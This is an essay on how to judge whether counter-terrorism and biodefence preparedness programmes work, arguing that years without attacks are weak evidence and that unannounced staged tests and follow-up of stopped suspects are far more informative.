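When a programme succeeds in preventing attacks, there are few attacks to justify its budget. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) describes the problem as "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." In its example, scientists warned in the 1980s that ozone loss would cause skin cancer, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, and a critic later cited the warnings as an exaggerated prediction that had not come true.

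Public health officials call the result the cycle of panic and neglect. The New Republic's *America's Coming Public Health Crisis* describes it as a rush of money during an outbreak followed by a lapse in attention. Funding for biological defence has followed a similar pattern. Federal funds for state, local and tribal health preparedness fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, according to KFF Health News' *How the US Invested in the War on Terrorism*. The long period without another attack gave legislators little reason to protect the money.

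Officials can defend even a useless programme by saying that it is working if there are no attacks and that it needs more money if there is one. But if a year without attacks is evidence that a programme works, an attack must be evidence that it does not, so officials who would draw the same conclusion from either outcome are not using the record as evidence.

Waiting for more years without a successful attack is a very slow way to learn how well a programme works. In the scenario with more attempts, ten such years are only about 1.2 times as likely with a programme that stops 90% of attempts as with one that stops 50%.

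Staged attempts would be far more informative. Catching 18 out of 20 is about 1,600 times as likely for a programme that stops 90% of attempts as for one that stops 50%. The people running the programme should not know when a test is coming, and the staged attempts would have to resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure when so few real plots are public. Similarly, the BioWatch reviewers wanted operational tests of the monitors because years of alerts without an attack could not show whether the system would work during one.

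Emergencies can also test the parts of a programme that have other uses. Undark (2020) reported that the American response to Covid-19 suffered from too few tests, shortages of medical supplies and understaffed local health departments, despite the money spent on preparedness after 2001. These failures were strong evidence that the general health system was weak. They did not show whether the original spending had been wasted or later cuts had undone it, and they did not test the police's ability to stop a plot.

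A programme that passes every test may still be unnecessary if nobody is trying to attack. Following up people whom the authorities stopped can help show whether anyone is. Mueller and Stewart looked at suspected terrorists who were convicted on minor charges in American courts and released after short sentences. None appeared to have plotted or carried out terrorism afterwards. Mueller and Stewart argue that these people either were never likely to attack or lost interest once caught. Another possibility is that the authorities kept watching them.

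A useful programme should therefore have evidence that it catches realistic test cases and has stopped people making real attempts. If it passes the tests but has nobody to stop, it may still be worth a small budget as insurance, and the break-even probability can be used to work out how small. If it fails the tests, a large number of plots is a reason to replace it rather than give it more money.
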